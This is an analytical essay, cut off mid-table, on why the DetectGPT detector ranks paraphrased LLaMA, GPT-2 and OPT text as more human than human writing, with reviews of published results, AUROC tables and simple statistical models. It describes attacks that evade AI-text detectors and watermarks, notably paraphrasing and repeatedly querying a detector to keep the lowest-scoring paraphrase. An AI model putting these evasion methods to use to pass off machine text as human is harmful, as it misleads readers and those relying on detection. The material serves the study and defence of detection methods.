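LLaMA generated all the text in the mixtures that DetectGPT had to judge, some of it with a watermark and some without. Kirchenbauer and colleagues admit that they chose this setup mainly for convenience and that it probably gave retrieval and DetectGPT too much of an advantage.

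DetectGPT did badly on the mixtures anyway. According to the paper's main text, detectors other than the watermark struggle as the passage grows because the original fragments make up less of the input, and the effect is more drastic for DetectGPT. This explanation works for retrieval, which looks for a match with the original text, but it fits DetectGPT poorly because the surrounding text came from the same model and should also have looked machine-written.

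The watermark itself may have lowered the scores. At each step, it pseudo-randomly marks part of the vocabulary and raises the chance that the model will pick a marked token. At a strength Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe as in line with their main experiments, it multiplies a marked token's odds by about 7.4. Suppose LLaMA gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the second is marked. The watermarked model then picks the second word 83% of the time. Watermarked text would therefore contain many words that are only the second most likely under unmodified LLaMA, which was the scoring model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not test this explanation or report DetectGPT's scores for wholly watermarked text.

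The paper reports reversed scores only for the two paraphrasers. Its score charts include the 25% copy-paste mixtures, and the appendix calls DetectGPT's behaviour on copy-paste text "somewhat unremarkable" next to the paraphrase results. The copy-paste experiment is therefore not a second example of the reversal. It also doesn't show what happens when a person blends machine text into their own, because its mixtures contained no human text.

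### How the other detectors did

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval as a defence against paraphrasing. The model's owner stores everything the model generates, and the detector searches that store for a close match to the suspect text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. Retrieval did at least as well as the watermark on both paraphrasers.

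The retrieval result helps interpret the DetectGPT result because both methods were tested on paraphrased, unwatermarked LLaMA text. The paraphrases still shared enough words with the originals for a search to match them. DetectGPT couldn't use this overlap because it relies only on probabilities and has no original to compare against.

Watermark detection improved steadily with text length, as the watermark's designers expected. Its AUROC was above 0.999 without an attack. With 600-token texts, it was still above 0.9 after either paraphraser had shortened them. With texts of about 200 tokens, paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15.

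The watermark was harder to detect after the copy-paste attack. When watermarked text made up 25% of the passage, the AUROC fell below 0.7 at 200 tokens and below 0.85 at 600. (The paper's introduction gives a figure above 0.95 for what looks like the same 600-token setting.) WinMax, a variant of the detector that searches for the stretch of text with the strongest watermark, was the only method that reached the reliability Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted under the strongest attacks.

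RADAR is a classifier trained in competition with a paraphraser so that it would learn to catch reworded text. The public version targets Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and reads at most 512 tokens. RADAR did well against GPT-3.5's paraphrases and reasonably well against paraphrasing overall. On the copy-paste mixtures, both RADAR and retrieval did worse than the watermark at false positive rates below 10%, and when only 10% of the target text remained, both eventually got worse as the passage grew. Other detectors therefore also had trouble with longer texts, but only DetectGPT scored the paraphrased texts as more human than human writing.

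### An unexplained result with no baseline

Kirchenbauer and colleagues call DetectGPT's performance "somewhat surprising" and say they are unsure why it did so poorly at detecting LLaMA's text. They suspect that differences in size and quality might interact in subtle ways among three models: LLaMA, which wrote and scored the text; T5-3B, which filled the masks; and the paraphraser. They also think the method might need more careful tuning. They did not test these ideas and left the question to DetectGPT's developers and other researchers.

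The most serious gap is that the paper's charts show DetectGPT only on attacked text. Without its AUROC on the same LLaMA passages before paraphrasing, we can't tell how much of the failure the paraphrasers caused. Other results suggest the AUROC was already low. On unedited news text, Su and colleagues measured 0.74 for LLaMA-13B, compared with 0.99 for GPT-2 XL. On Wikipedia paragraphs from LLaMA-13B, DetectGPT did no better than chance. Their model was nearly twice the size of LLaMA-7B and their passages were much shorter, so 0.74 is at best a rough guide to the missing number. If it is about right, the paraphrasers had to lower the scores much less than they would have with GPT-2.

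DetectGPT also has difficulty with later models in the family. *DetectAnyLLM* reports a test on Llama-3.1-8B in which DetectGPT's AUROC was about 0.80 on text the model had generated and 0.65 on text it had rewritten. Rewriting clearly makes DetectGPT less accurate, but it doesn't always reverse the ranking, since both figures are well above 0.5.

### One source model and one kind of text

The reversal occurred with both paraphrasers, so a quirk of DIPPER alone can't explain it. The experiment otherwise used only one source model, one scoring model, one mask-filling model and one kind of text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues repeated their paraphrase attacks with two more source models and on legal, medical, patent, Wikipedia and programming text, but only to test the watermark.

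An earlier experiment by Krishna and colleagues gives some support from a different setting. They used DIPPER to paraphrase 300-token passages from GPT-3.5 and cut the human, machine and paraphrased texts to the same number of words. DetectGPT detected none of the GPT-3.5 texts at a 1% false positive rate, so they raised the rate to 20%, at which random scores would detect 20% of the machine texts.

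| DIPPER setting | Wikipedia continuations caught | Long answers to questions caught |
|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 26.5% | 67% |
| Word change 20 | 12.5% | 54% |
| Word change 40 | 8.0% | 36% |
| Word change 60 | 7.0% | 23% |
| Word change 60, reordering 60 | 4.5% | 14% |

On the Wikipedia continuations, even the mildest paraphrase lowered DetectGPT's detection rate below the 20% that random scores would give. With 200 texts, the standard error at 20% is about 3 percentage points, so 4.5% is not a chance result. These are detection rates at one threshold, not AUROCs, but a reversal would produce such rates. The texts were also of equal length.

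On the long answers, with the same source model and paraphraser, DetectGPT's detection rate stayed above 20% until the strongest setting. At that setting it caught 14 of 100 texts, which could be random variation. Whether paraphrasing takes DetectGPT below chance evidently depends heavily on the kind of text.

The kind of text affects how well DetectGPT works even without paraphrasing. *Who Wrote This?* (2024) tested it on news articles and on stories from five source models, with 500 machine and 500 human texts in each test, and reported the results as AUROCs.

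| Source model | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the news figures are far enough below 0.5 to count as reversals, even though the text was unedited. The news articles weren't hard to detect in general, since plain log-likelihood per token averaged 0.91 on them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also used news. If they had used stories, DetectGPT might have started high enough for the paraphrased text to still score above human text.

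The result also may not extend to DetectGPT's successors. Shill and Nandi tested Fast-DetectGPT on a 2026 sample of 100 human and 100 machine documents from eight domains, and measured an AUROC of 0.95 on clean text and 0.96 after a paraphrase attack.

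## Why paraphrased machine text can score below human text

If paraphrasing only removed what makes machine text recognisable, paraphrased text would score about the same as human text, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. That would defeat DetectGPT but would not explain a reversal, in which paraphrased text scores below human text. A reversal can occur without a difference in length. Krishna and colleagues cut their human and paraphrased texts to the same number of words, and DetectGPT's detection rate still fell below chance on some of them.

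The earlier calculation of the sign of $d$ gives a condition for a reversal. For any passage, $d$ is the average log-probability of the passage's own words in the blanks minus that of T5's replacements. Attacked text scores below human text on average when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}\left[\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(\tilde{w} \mid c)\right] < \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(\tilde{w} \mid c)\right]$$

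In words, the paraphraser's words must have a smaller advantage over T5's than a human writer's words have. It isn't enough for the scoring model to like the paraphraser's words less than the source model's. (The condition is about averages and AUROC is about pairs, but the two normally agree unless the score distributions have very different shapes.)

### Losing the source model's preferences

The usual explanation is that paraphrasing removes words to which the source model assigns high probability. These words give machine text its high $d$. A paraphraser chooses words by its own probabilities, so $d$ falls.

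In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) consider the set of all sentences with the same meaning as a given sentence, and the subset that the source model might have written. If the subset is much smaller, a random sentence from the full set will probably lie outside it, where a detector with a low false positive rate seldom flags anything. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that language models "watermark themselves implicitly" through their preferred phrasings. On either account, paraphrased text looks like text that the source model did not write. Human text already looks that way, so both accounts predict that the paraphrased text's score will fall to the human level and no further.

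A simple model, which is not from either paper, makes this explicit. Let $D$ be the average $d$ of the source model's own text and $H$ the average for human text. Suppose the paraphraser replaces a fraction $f$ of the words, and its words do exactly as well as a human's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{attacked}}] = (1-f)\,D + f\,H$$

With $D = 12$ and $H = 1$, replacing 40% of the words gives 7.6 and replacing 90% gives 2.1. The result reaches $H$ only when the paraphraser replaces every word, and it never falls below $H$.

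Krishna and colleagues' results for two open source models mostly follow this pattern. The figures are the percentages of machine texts that DetectGPT caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| DIPPER setting | GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | GPT-2 XL, long answers | OPT-13B, Wikipedia | OPT-13B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 70.3 | 74.9 | 14.3 | 29.8 |
| Word change 20 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
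| Word change 40 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Word change 60 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Word change 60, reordering 60 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

DetectGPT's detection rate falls with each increase in paraphrasing strength. For GPT-2 XL, it drops from 70.3% to 4.6%, which is still well above the 1% that random scores would give. The drop therefore shows that paraphrasing evades detection, but it is not evidence that paraphrased text scores as more human than human writing.

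The Wikipedia column for OPT-13B is the exception. When Krishna and colleagues set the threshold on a random half of the human texts, the other half had a false positive rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, so a detection rate of 0.8% is indistinguishable from chance. The 0.3% rate is too low to be explained by chance. Assuming 3,000 passages, the number of prompts they began with, it would mean 9 detections, while random scores would give 30. Losing the source model's preferences can't alone produce a rate that low.

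The simple model ignores the changed context around the words a paraphraser keeps. A word that suited the original sentence may suit the new one less well, so the kept words could also lose some of their advantage. Paraphrased text could therefore approach the human level well before the paraphraser has replaced every word. To fall below that level, it would still need some words that score lower than a human's.

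### Words that resemble the mask-filling model's

One way for this to happen depends on T5, which writes the replacements. Suppose that, given the surrounding text $c$, the paraphraser's words follow the same distribution $q$ as T5's fills. The average score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid c] = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\log p(w \mid c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w} \sim q}\left[\log p(\tilde{w} \mid c)\right] = 0$$

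Both terms average the same quantity over the same distribution, so they are equal for any scoring model. The two sets of words are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them does not change the probability of the pair. This argument is also not from the papers. It is exact for $d$ but approximate for $z$, because the random fills also affect the standard deviation in the denominator.

If human text has a positive average $d$, it will rank above text whose average is zero, even if the difference is small. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.45 means the human average is only about a sixth of a standard deviation higher.

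The argument has two premises, and both are open to doubt. The first is that the paraphraser writes like T5. DIPPER does derive from T5, and so does Parrot, the 222-million-parameter paraphraser that Sadasivan and colleagues used against DetectGPT, but models with a common origin needn't have the same distribution after further training. T5 also predicts a missing phrase only from the text around it, while a paraphraser receives the whole sentence it is rewording. If the original says that a football draw took place at 10.30pm Thai time, DIPPER can keep the time, whereas T5 has to predict one when it is masked. If the scoring model assigns the true time a higher probability than T5's replacement, the paraphrase will get a positive $d$.

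The second premise is that human text has a positive average $d$. *DetectAnyLLM* says the opposite, that rewording human text tends to raise its log-probability because the model assigns the fills a higher probability than the words they replace. Human text would then average below zero, and T5-like text would rank above it. *DetectAnyLLM* offers this as the reasoning behind the method but does not measure it, and elsewhere describes the human score as close to 0. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that human text scored higher under a larger scoring model, which suggests that the sign can vary. A positive average is more plausible for LLaMA-7B than for a small GPT-2.

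The editing test by Mitchell and colleagues, in which T5-3B also did the rewriting, is compatible with the argument. They replaced nearly a quarter of the words at most, and the argument predicts a reversal only after many more replacements. If replaced words contribute zero and the rest keep their full advantage, attacked text falls below human text when

$$(1-f)\,D < H, \quad \text{or} \quad f > 1 - \frac{H}{D}$$

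The editor would have to replace 92% of the words if $D = 12$ and $H = 1$, but only 40% if $D = 5$ and $H = 3$.

The amount of paraphrasing needed to reverse the scores therefore depends on how well the detector separates machine and human text to begin with, ranging from a moderate paraphrase when it barely separates them to an almost complete rewrite when it separates them easily. This could help explain the LLaMA result, since other tests suggest DetectGPT was already weak on text from LLaMA models. It also agrees with the table above, where the below-chance rates occur in the column with the lowest starting rate.

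### Less predictable text

Paraphrasing can also make a whole text harder for the scoring model to predict. Sadasivan and colleagues used Parrot to paraphrase text from GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and OPT-1.3B once, sentence by sentence. The news tests used 1,000 human and 1,000 machine passages of about 300 tokens, and the other tests used 500 of each, about 200 tokens long. The Kafkai dataset contains web articles on subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity. The table gives each detector's AUROC before and after the paraphrase. DetectGPT used $d$ and ten copies.

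| Source model and text | Average log-likelihood | DetectGPT | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, news | 0.879 → 0.171 | 0.976 → 0.587 | 0.617 → 0.916 |
| OPT-1.3B, news | 0.918 → 0.241 | 0.900 → 0.453 | 0.482 → 0.868 |
| GPT-2 Medium, medical text | 0.804 → 0.400 | 0.973 → 0.796 | 0.615 → 0.798 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Kafkai | 0.865 → 0.497 | 0.976 → 0.757 | 0.394 → 0.651 |

On news, plain log-likelihood reversed, with the paraphrased GPT-2 text less predictable than the human text in 83% of pairs. DetectGPT fell a long way but ended above 0.5 in every test except OPT-1.3B, where it ended at 0.453. With 1,000 passages in each class, the standard error is about 0.013, so the reversal is small but real. The normalised score $z$ gave 0.410 on the same text.

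The effect of using more copies supports this reading of the OPT result. With one copy, the AUROC was 0.487. Using ten copies removes much of the random error from $d$, and the AUROC fell further below 0.5, as expected if attacked text really has the lower average $d$. For GPT-2 on news, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.566 to 0.587, further above 0.5.

DetectGPT caught 1.8% of the paraphrased OPT texts at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than random scores would, even though its AUROC was below 0.5.

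The entropy detector treats high entropy (more spread-out predictions) as a sign of machine text, because Mitchell and colleagues found that machine text more often had the higher value. After the paraphrase, it ranked 92% of the GPT-2 news pairs correctly, up from 62%, so the scoring model's predictions were usually more spread out for paraphrased text than for human text. Some of the fall in likelihood therefore comes from contexts in which any next word is hard to predict, and not only from the paraphraser's choice of words. In Mitchell and colleagues' own editing test, the entropy detector also improved slightly as T5 replaced up to 24% of the text.

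An example from the appendix of Sadasivan and colleagues suggests one reason a paraphrase can be less predictable than the original. A machine-written passage about a football cup repeats almost the same sentence for each round, using either "drawn on live television" or "conducted on live television". DIPPER's paraphrase says that one draw "was made on live TV" and another "took place live on Thai TV". A language model gives high probability to a phrase that has just appeared several times, so varying the phrase lowers the text's likelihood even though it improves the prose.

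Paraphrases may also fit the surrounding text less well. Krishna and colleagues tested RankGen, a model trained to recognise good continuations of a prompt, as a makeshift detector. It flagged 13.5% of GPT-2 XL's texts before paraphrasing and 28.5% after DIPPER paraphrased them at its strongest setting. They attribute the rise to the paraphrases being poorer continuations. In a separate comparison, they found that versions of DIPPER without access to the surrounding text wrote worse paraphrases that fitted the prompt less well. Parrot also lacked that access because it worked one sentence at a time.

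The loss of predictability varies with the paraphraser. In an earlier version of Sadasivan and colleagues' paper, watermarked text had a perplexity of 6.7 before paraphrasing. A paraphraser based on PEGASUS, a summarisation model, raised this to 10.2, and two based on T5 raised it to 16.7 and 18.7. A paraphraser closely related to the source model may reduce predictability much less. When Llama-2-7B paraphrased text from Llama-2-13B, a detector using average log-likelihood still caught 65% of it at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 99% before paraphrasing. On GPT-2 news text paraphrased by Parrot, the same kind of detector caught 0.3%, compared with 11% before paraphrasing.

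#### What the subtraction cancels

DetectGPT is partly protected from a general fall in likelihood. The copies keep the words outside the blanks, so anything that makes those words less likely lowers the likelihood of the passage and its copies equally, and subtracting one from the other cancels the effect.

Paraphrasing raised the perplexity of the GPT-2 news text from 15.58 to 20.06, measured with OPT-13B. Log-likelihood therefore fell by 0.25 per token, or about 76 over 300 tokens. If the fall is spread evenly, roughly 64 of it is outside the blanks and cancels, while the other 11 or so is inside them. Some of that also cancels if the harder context makes T5's words less likely too.

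The cancellation protects the ranking less than these figures suggest, because the subtraction also removes most of the variation between passages. This makes DetectGPT sensitive, but it also means that a small shift in $d$ can matter as much as a large shift in raw likelihood. To compare the two shifts, one can assume bell curves of equal width and convert each AUROC into a distance between averages, in standard deviations. By this measure, the paraphrase moved log-likelihood by about 3.0 and DetectGPT by 2.5 on GPT-2 news text, and by 3.0 and 2.0 for OPT-1.3B. On medical text both moved by about 1.6, and on Kafkai log-likelihood moved by 1.6 and DetectGPT by 1.8. DetectGPT ended with a higher AUROC than log-likelihood in every test, but for GPT-2 this was largely because it started higher.

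#### When lower likelihood reverses DetectGPT

The part of the fall that remains in $d$ can make paraphrased text score below human text if T5 repairs the paraphraser's bad wording. Suppose the scoring model gives an awkward word from the paraphraser a probability of 0.02 and T5's replacement 0.10. The blank contributes $\log(0.02/0.10) = -1.6$. If a human writer's word at a similar point has a probability of 0.12, the contribution is +0.2. A few blanks like the first would outweigh many like the second, so the text does not have to be awkward throughout to score below human text.

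For a paraphrase to get a low score, the paraphraser's words have to be less likely than the words T5 would put in the same place. Low likelihood alone is not enough. An unusual name or number lowers the likelihood of a passage, but T5's replacement may be even less likely, in which case $d$ rises.

Kafkai helps separate this explanation from the loss of the source model's preferences. Its perplexity under OPT-13B rose by only 5%, from 19.11 to 20.01, so the paraphrase hardly made the text less predictable to a different and much larger model. Log-likelihood fell to 0.497, almost exactly chance, as expected if the paraphrase had only removed GPT-2's preferences. On news, where perplexity rose by 29% for GPT-2 and 50% for OPT-1.3B, log-likelihood fell far below chance. Medical text fits this pattern less well, since its perplexity also rose by 29% but log-likelihood fell only to 0.400. Four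 tests can't establish a relationship, but they suggest that plain likelihood reverses because the paraphrased text is less predictable in general. *DetectAnyLLM* later reported another difference between the two scores, with 0.434 for likelihood and 0.506 for DetectGPT on human text that language models had rewritten.

For DetectGPT itself, we can't tell from the published figures how much of the reversal came from the repair of bad wording and how much from resemblance to T5. OPT-1.3B had the largest rise in perplexity and was the only source model for which $d$ reversed after one paraphrase, as we would expect if paraphrasing repaired bad wording. But its text also started with the lowest AUROC. And if each source model did its own scoring, as is standard for DetectGPT, OPT-1.3B was the larger scorer and probably gave human text a higher $d$. Both conditions would also make a reversal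 through resemblance to T5 more likely, and Parrot is a T5 model.

### Choosing the lowest-scoring paraphrase

An attacker who can query the detector can also get machine text to score below human text by choosing among paraphrases. Sadasivan and colleagues made ten paraphrases of each GPT-2 news passage and kept the one that DetectGPT scored lowest. This gave an AUROC of 0.202, compared with 0.587 for a single paraphrase. Selecting the lowest score produces a low AUROC even when the paraphrases typically score like human text, so the result is weaker evidence of a reversal than the number suggests.

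If paraphrases and human texts have exactly the same score distribution, comparing one paraphrase with one human text gives an AUROC of 0.5. If we instead take the lowest score from ten paraphrases with independent scores, the AUROC falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. The lowest paraphrase scores higher than the human text only if all ten do, which means the human text has the lowest of eleven scores, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be lowest. With $n$ paraphrases, the AUROC is $1/(n+1)$.

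For the other three tests the attacker chose from five paraphrases, which makes the figure from selection alone 1/6, or 0.17.

| Source model and text | Number to choose from | Selection alone | DetectGPT, one copy | DetectGPT, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, news | 10 | 0.09 | 0.566 → 0.115 | 0.587 → 0.202 |
| OPT-1.3B, news | 5 | 0.17 | 0.487 → 0.162 | 0.453 → 0.244 |
| GPT-2 Medium, medical text | 5 | 0.17 | 0.671 → 0.330 | 0.796 → 0.601 |
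| GPT-2 Medium, Kafkai | 5 | 0.17 | 0.661 → 0.353 | 0.757 → 0.532 |

In the last two columns, the first figure is for one paraphrase and the second is for the lowest-scoring of several. The one-copy result for OPT-1.3B is very close to what selection alone predicts. A single paraphrase was nearly indistinguishable from human text, at 0.487, and choosing the lowest-scoring of five gave 0.162, compared with a predicted 0.167.

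The score falls less with ten copies, probably because the paraphrases' scores are less independent. Paraphrases of one passage share its subject and much of its content, so they tend to score alike, and an attacker gains less by picking the lowest-scoring one. When DetectGPT uses only one copy, each score contains a large random error that changes with every query, and the attacker can exploit this variation. Using more copies therefore makes DetectGPT harder to attack in this way.

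Sadasivan and colleagues' most quoted figures need careful reading for the same reason. In the later version of the paper, the section on unwatermarked text states that DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, which clearly describes a single paraphrase of GPT-2 Medium's news text. (The appendix gives 0.976 and 0.587 for what appears to be the same test.) The introduction to the earlier version reports a drop from 96.5% to 25.2% for zero-shot detectors with a T5-based paraphraser, and doesn't mention repeated queries. But 25.2% is much closer to the 0.202 for the lowest-scoring of ten paraphrases than to any DetectGPT result after one, so it most likely describes the attack with repeated queries. Reading it as the effect of one paraphrase would suggest a far stronger reversal than the detailed results support.

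The earlier version also reports that DetectGPT fell from 82% to 18% under recursive paraphrasing, in which DIPPER rewords its own output several times. The attacker again kept whichever round scored lowest. If there were five rounds, as in the paper's other recursive attacks, this selection alone could produce a figure of about 17%.

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once, so selection among paraphrases did not contribute to their below-chance detection rates or to the 0.453 for OPT-1.3B.

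### The case of GPT-3.5

The reversal that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 is the hardest to explain. They chose GPT-3.5 partly because earlier attacks had used less capable paraphrasers based on T5. GPT-3.5 does not derive from T5, so the shared-distribution argument doesn't strictly apply.

Low likelihood is not an obvious explanation either. Text from ChatGPT tends to be more predictable than human text, even to an unrelated model, as Bao and colleagues' tests showed. In *Who Wrote This?*, DetectGPT tended to rank unedited GPT-3.5 news articles below human ones, although plain likelihood generally separated machine news from human news well. GPT-3.5 can apparently write text that is more predictable than a person's and still has a lower DetectGPT score. (A paraphrase that shortens LLaMA's text by half or more may be less predictable than GPT-3.5's ordinary prose.)

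A looser version of the resemblance argument could explain this case, though this is conjecture. In very conventional prose, many blanks have one obvious filling, so T5 will often restore the original words. A blank restored exactly contributes zero to $d$. Suppose T5 restores half the blanks in a GPT-3.5 paraphrase but only a fifth of those in human text, and the original words have an average advantage of 0.5 in the remaining blanks of both. The average blank then contributes 0.25 for the paraphrase and 0.40 for the human text. The paraphrase scores lower because it is more predictable, which is the opposite of what happens when T5 repairs awkward wording.

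Researchers could tell these explanations apart with data DetectGPT already produces. They could count how often T5 restores the original words in human and paraphrased text. Where T5 chooses different words, they could compare the probabilities the scoring model gives to the original words and to the replacements. They could also repeat the test on DIPPER's output with a mask-filling model from another family. If resemblance to T5 causes the reversal, the paraphrased text should then regain some of its lead over human text.

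## Why the reversal appeared at larger lengths

In the 2023 experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the AUROC was above 0.5 for short passages and below 0.5 for long ones. The mechanisms described so far do not explain this change, because they can put paraphrased text below human text at any length. Averaging over a longer passage should move the AUROC further from 0.5 with almost any score, but without changing which side of 0.5 it is on. The reversal therefore needs some additional cause.

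### Amplification

A simple model, not from the papers, shows how amplification works. Suppose each copy of a passage has $n$ blanks, and a blank in attacked text adds $\Delta$ more to the score, on average, than a blank in human text. If $\Delta$ is negative, the paraphraser's words have a smaller advantage over T5's than a human writer's words do. Suppose also that the blanks' contributions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.

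Over a whole passage, the average difference between attacked and human text is $n\Delta$. Each passage's total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, so the difference between two passages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$. The AUROC is the probability that the attacked passage has the higher total:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{n\Delta}{\sqrt{2n}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

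Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With $\Delta = -0.2$, the difference is barely visible in a single blank, where the AUROC is 0.44, but the AUROC falls to 0.33 for 10 blanks, 0.19 for 40 and 0.11 for 75, so the reversal is almost complete in a long passage.

DetectGPT averages over 100 copies with different blanks, which removes some of the noise and makes $\Delta$ larger in these units, but the AUROC still depends on $\sqrt{n}$. Normalising doesn't change this pattern either, because $d$ grows in proportion to the passage's length and the standard deviation $s$ grows with the square root of the length, so $z = d/s$ also grows with the square root.

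The model assumes that all the random variation averages out, which is unrealistic. Some passages suit the scoring model better than others from beginning to end, because of their subject or style. Suppose each passage has its own random shift, the same for every blank in it, with standard deviation $\tau$. The formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\left(1/n + \tau^2\right)}}\right)$$

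As $n$ grows, the $1/n$ term shrinks toward zero but $\tau^2$ remains, so the AUROC levels off at $\Phi(\Delta / (\tau\sqrt{2}))$. With $\Delta = -0.2$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the AUROC is 0.35 at 10 blanks and 0.27 at 75, and it never falls below 0.24.

Real detectors show signs of this levelling off. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three zero-shot detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens from Wikipedia, news and product reviews. The machine text came from Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When passages were scored by their average log-likelihood under GPT-2, the standard deviation of the human scores fell from 1.37 at 10 tokens to 0.42 at 200. If all the variation averaged out, the 20-fold increase in length would have reduced the standard deviation to about 0.31.

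From these figures one can roughly separate the part of the variance that shrinks with length from the part that doesn't. At 200 tokens, the part that doesn't shrink makes up about half of the variance for human text and nearly three quarters for machine text. (This estimate uses only the two ends of the range, and the machine texts come from two generators with different sampling settings, which adds to the variation between documents.)

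Janga and Zhan estimate that, if the variance keeps shrinking, the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. But if the split above is right and the averages stay where they were at 200 tokens, the detection rate would level off at slightly under 50% as passages get longer.

The general formula for the minimum length has the same form as the one for watermarks, but the difference between the average token scores of machine and human text replaces the excess of marked words. The formula applies only when the machine average is higher, because when it is lower, no length is enough and more text makes detection worse. In the simple model with $\Delta = -0.2$, the share of attacked texts caught at a 5% false positive rate falls from 1.1% at 10 blanks to 0.2% at 40.

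Most detectors improve on longer texts. In Janga and Zhan's tests at a 5% false positive rate, log-likelihood caught 4% of machine texts at 10 tokens and 36% at 200, while Binoculars rose from 11% to 59%. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reached the same general conclusion with text from four 2023 models, sorted into 20-word length bands up to 360 words.

DetectGPT did unusually badly in that benchmark, with an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.36 on three test sets that mixed subjects, source models and attacks. The scoring model was GPT-Neo-2.7B. Wu and colleagues describe texts over 360 words as rare in their data, so a large reversal doesn't require long passages. If length amplifies the reversal, DetectGPT should have done even worse on the longest of these texts. The benchmark's summary isn't enough to check this because it reports the effect of length as an F1 score, which combines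 precision and recall at one threshold and doesn't measure how human and machine texts rank against each other.

### Crossing

Amplification can't explain the 2023 result on its own. With a constant $\Delta$, the AUROC stays on the same side of 0.5 at every length. DetectGPT ranked the paraphrased texts above the human ones at shorter lengths, so amplification alone would have moved its AUROC towards 1.

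For the AUROC to cross 0.5 in this model, the total difference between the classes has to change sign. The simplest example is a total difference of $a - bn$, in which attacked text has a fixed head start $a$ and loses $b$ with every blank:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{a - bn}{\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.1$, the AUROC is 0.59 at 10 blanks, 0.50 at 20 and 0.36 at 60. The table compares the three models. The word counts are based on DetectGPT's usual setting, which blanks out 15% of the words in pairs.

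| Blanks | Words in passage | Constant difference of −0.2 per blank | Same, with variation between passages | Total difference of 2 − 0.1n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 133 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 267 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 533 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 800 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The difference per blank could also change gradually. If it started at +0.1 and fell by 0.005 with each further blank, it would reach zero after 20 blanks. The total would not reach zero until after about 40, because the later negative differences would first have to cancel the earlier positive ones. The AUROC for the whole passage would therefore cross 0.5 at about twice the length at which the difference per blank changed sign.

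#### Human text that depends on what came before

One possible cause is that later words in human text depend more on earlier ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues scored the continuations without their openings. A human continuation of a news story may start with a surname or "the company", which LLaMA can't easily predict without the opening, and T5's replacement may be just as likely under LLaMA. After a few hundred tokens, the passage has introduced its own people and subjects, so LLaMA should give the writer's words a higher probability than T5's by a wider margin. Paraphrased text would gain less from this added context if the paraphraser kept varying its terms. Human text could then score lower than the paraphrase at short lengths and higher at long ones.

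Janga and Zhan's data confirm that context has a large effect, but not that it favours human text. Under GPT-2, the average log-likelihood per token rose from −5.48 at 10 tokens to −3.46 at 200 for human text, and from −5.35 to −3.00 for machine text. Machine text gained more, so its lead grew from 0.13 to 0.46. However, the text was unparaphrased, and the score was plain likelihood, which includes the general gain in predictability that DetectGPT's subtraction partly cancels. The average Binoculars score for human text was the same at every length. Researchers would therefore have to test DetectGPT itself to find out whether its per-blank difference changes along a passage.

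#### A few very bad words

The AUROC can also cross 0.5 as passages get longer even if the distribution of scores stays the same along the passage, provided the scores are too skewed to fit a bell curve. Suppose that 95% of the blanks in attacked text score 0.1 above the human level, the other 5% score 5 below it, and there is no other noise. The average blank is then 0.155 below the human level, but a short passage probably contains no low-scoring blanks, so the attacked text usually scores higher than human text. The AUROC is 0.60 at 10 blanks, because 60% of passages of that length contain no low-scoring blanks. It falls to 0.36 at 20 blanks and 0.13 at 40.

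This fits the idea that paraphrasers usually write well but sometimes choose an awkward word. But if that were the whole explanation, the average score of attacked text would be below the human average at every length, even where the AUROC is above 0.5. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' charts, the scores themselves changed order with length. If the curves are averages, as seems likely, occasional awkward words can't fully explain the reversal. Either the difference between human and attacked text really changed with length, or something about the measurement did.

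### T5 and the number of blanks

Mitchell and colleagues had already noticed that DetectGPT doesn't always improve with length. They sorted pairs of human and machine passages into three equal groups by length and calculated the AUROC for each group. The effect of length depended on the dataset and the source model, and in some cases the longest passages had lower AUROCs. They suggest that T5 may make mistakes when filling 20 or more blanks at once, and that filling them in smaller batches could help.

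At DetectGPT's usual setting, a passage of about 267 words has 20 blanks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues equate 250 tokens with about 200 words in one place and 800 tokens with about 500 words in another, so 267 words is roughly 330 to 430 tokens. The table applies the same conversions to the lengths in their experiment.

| Text | Tokens | Words | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 paraphrase | 300 | 190–240 | 14–18 |
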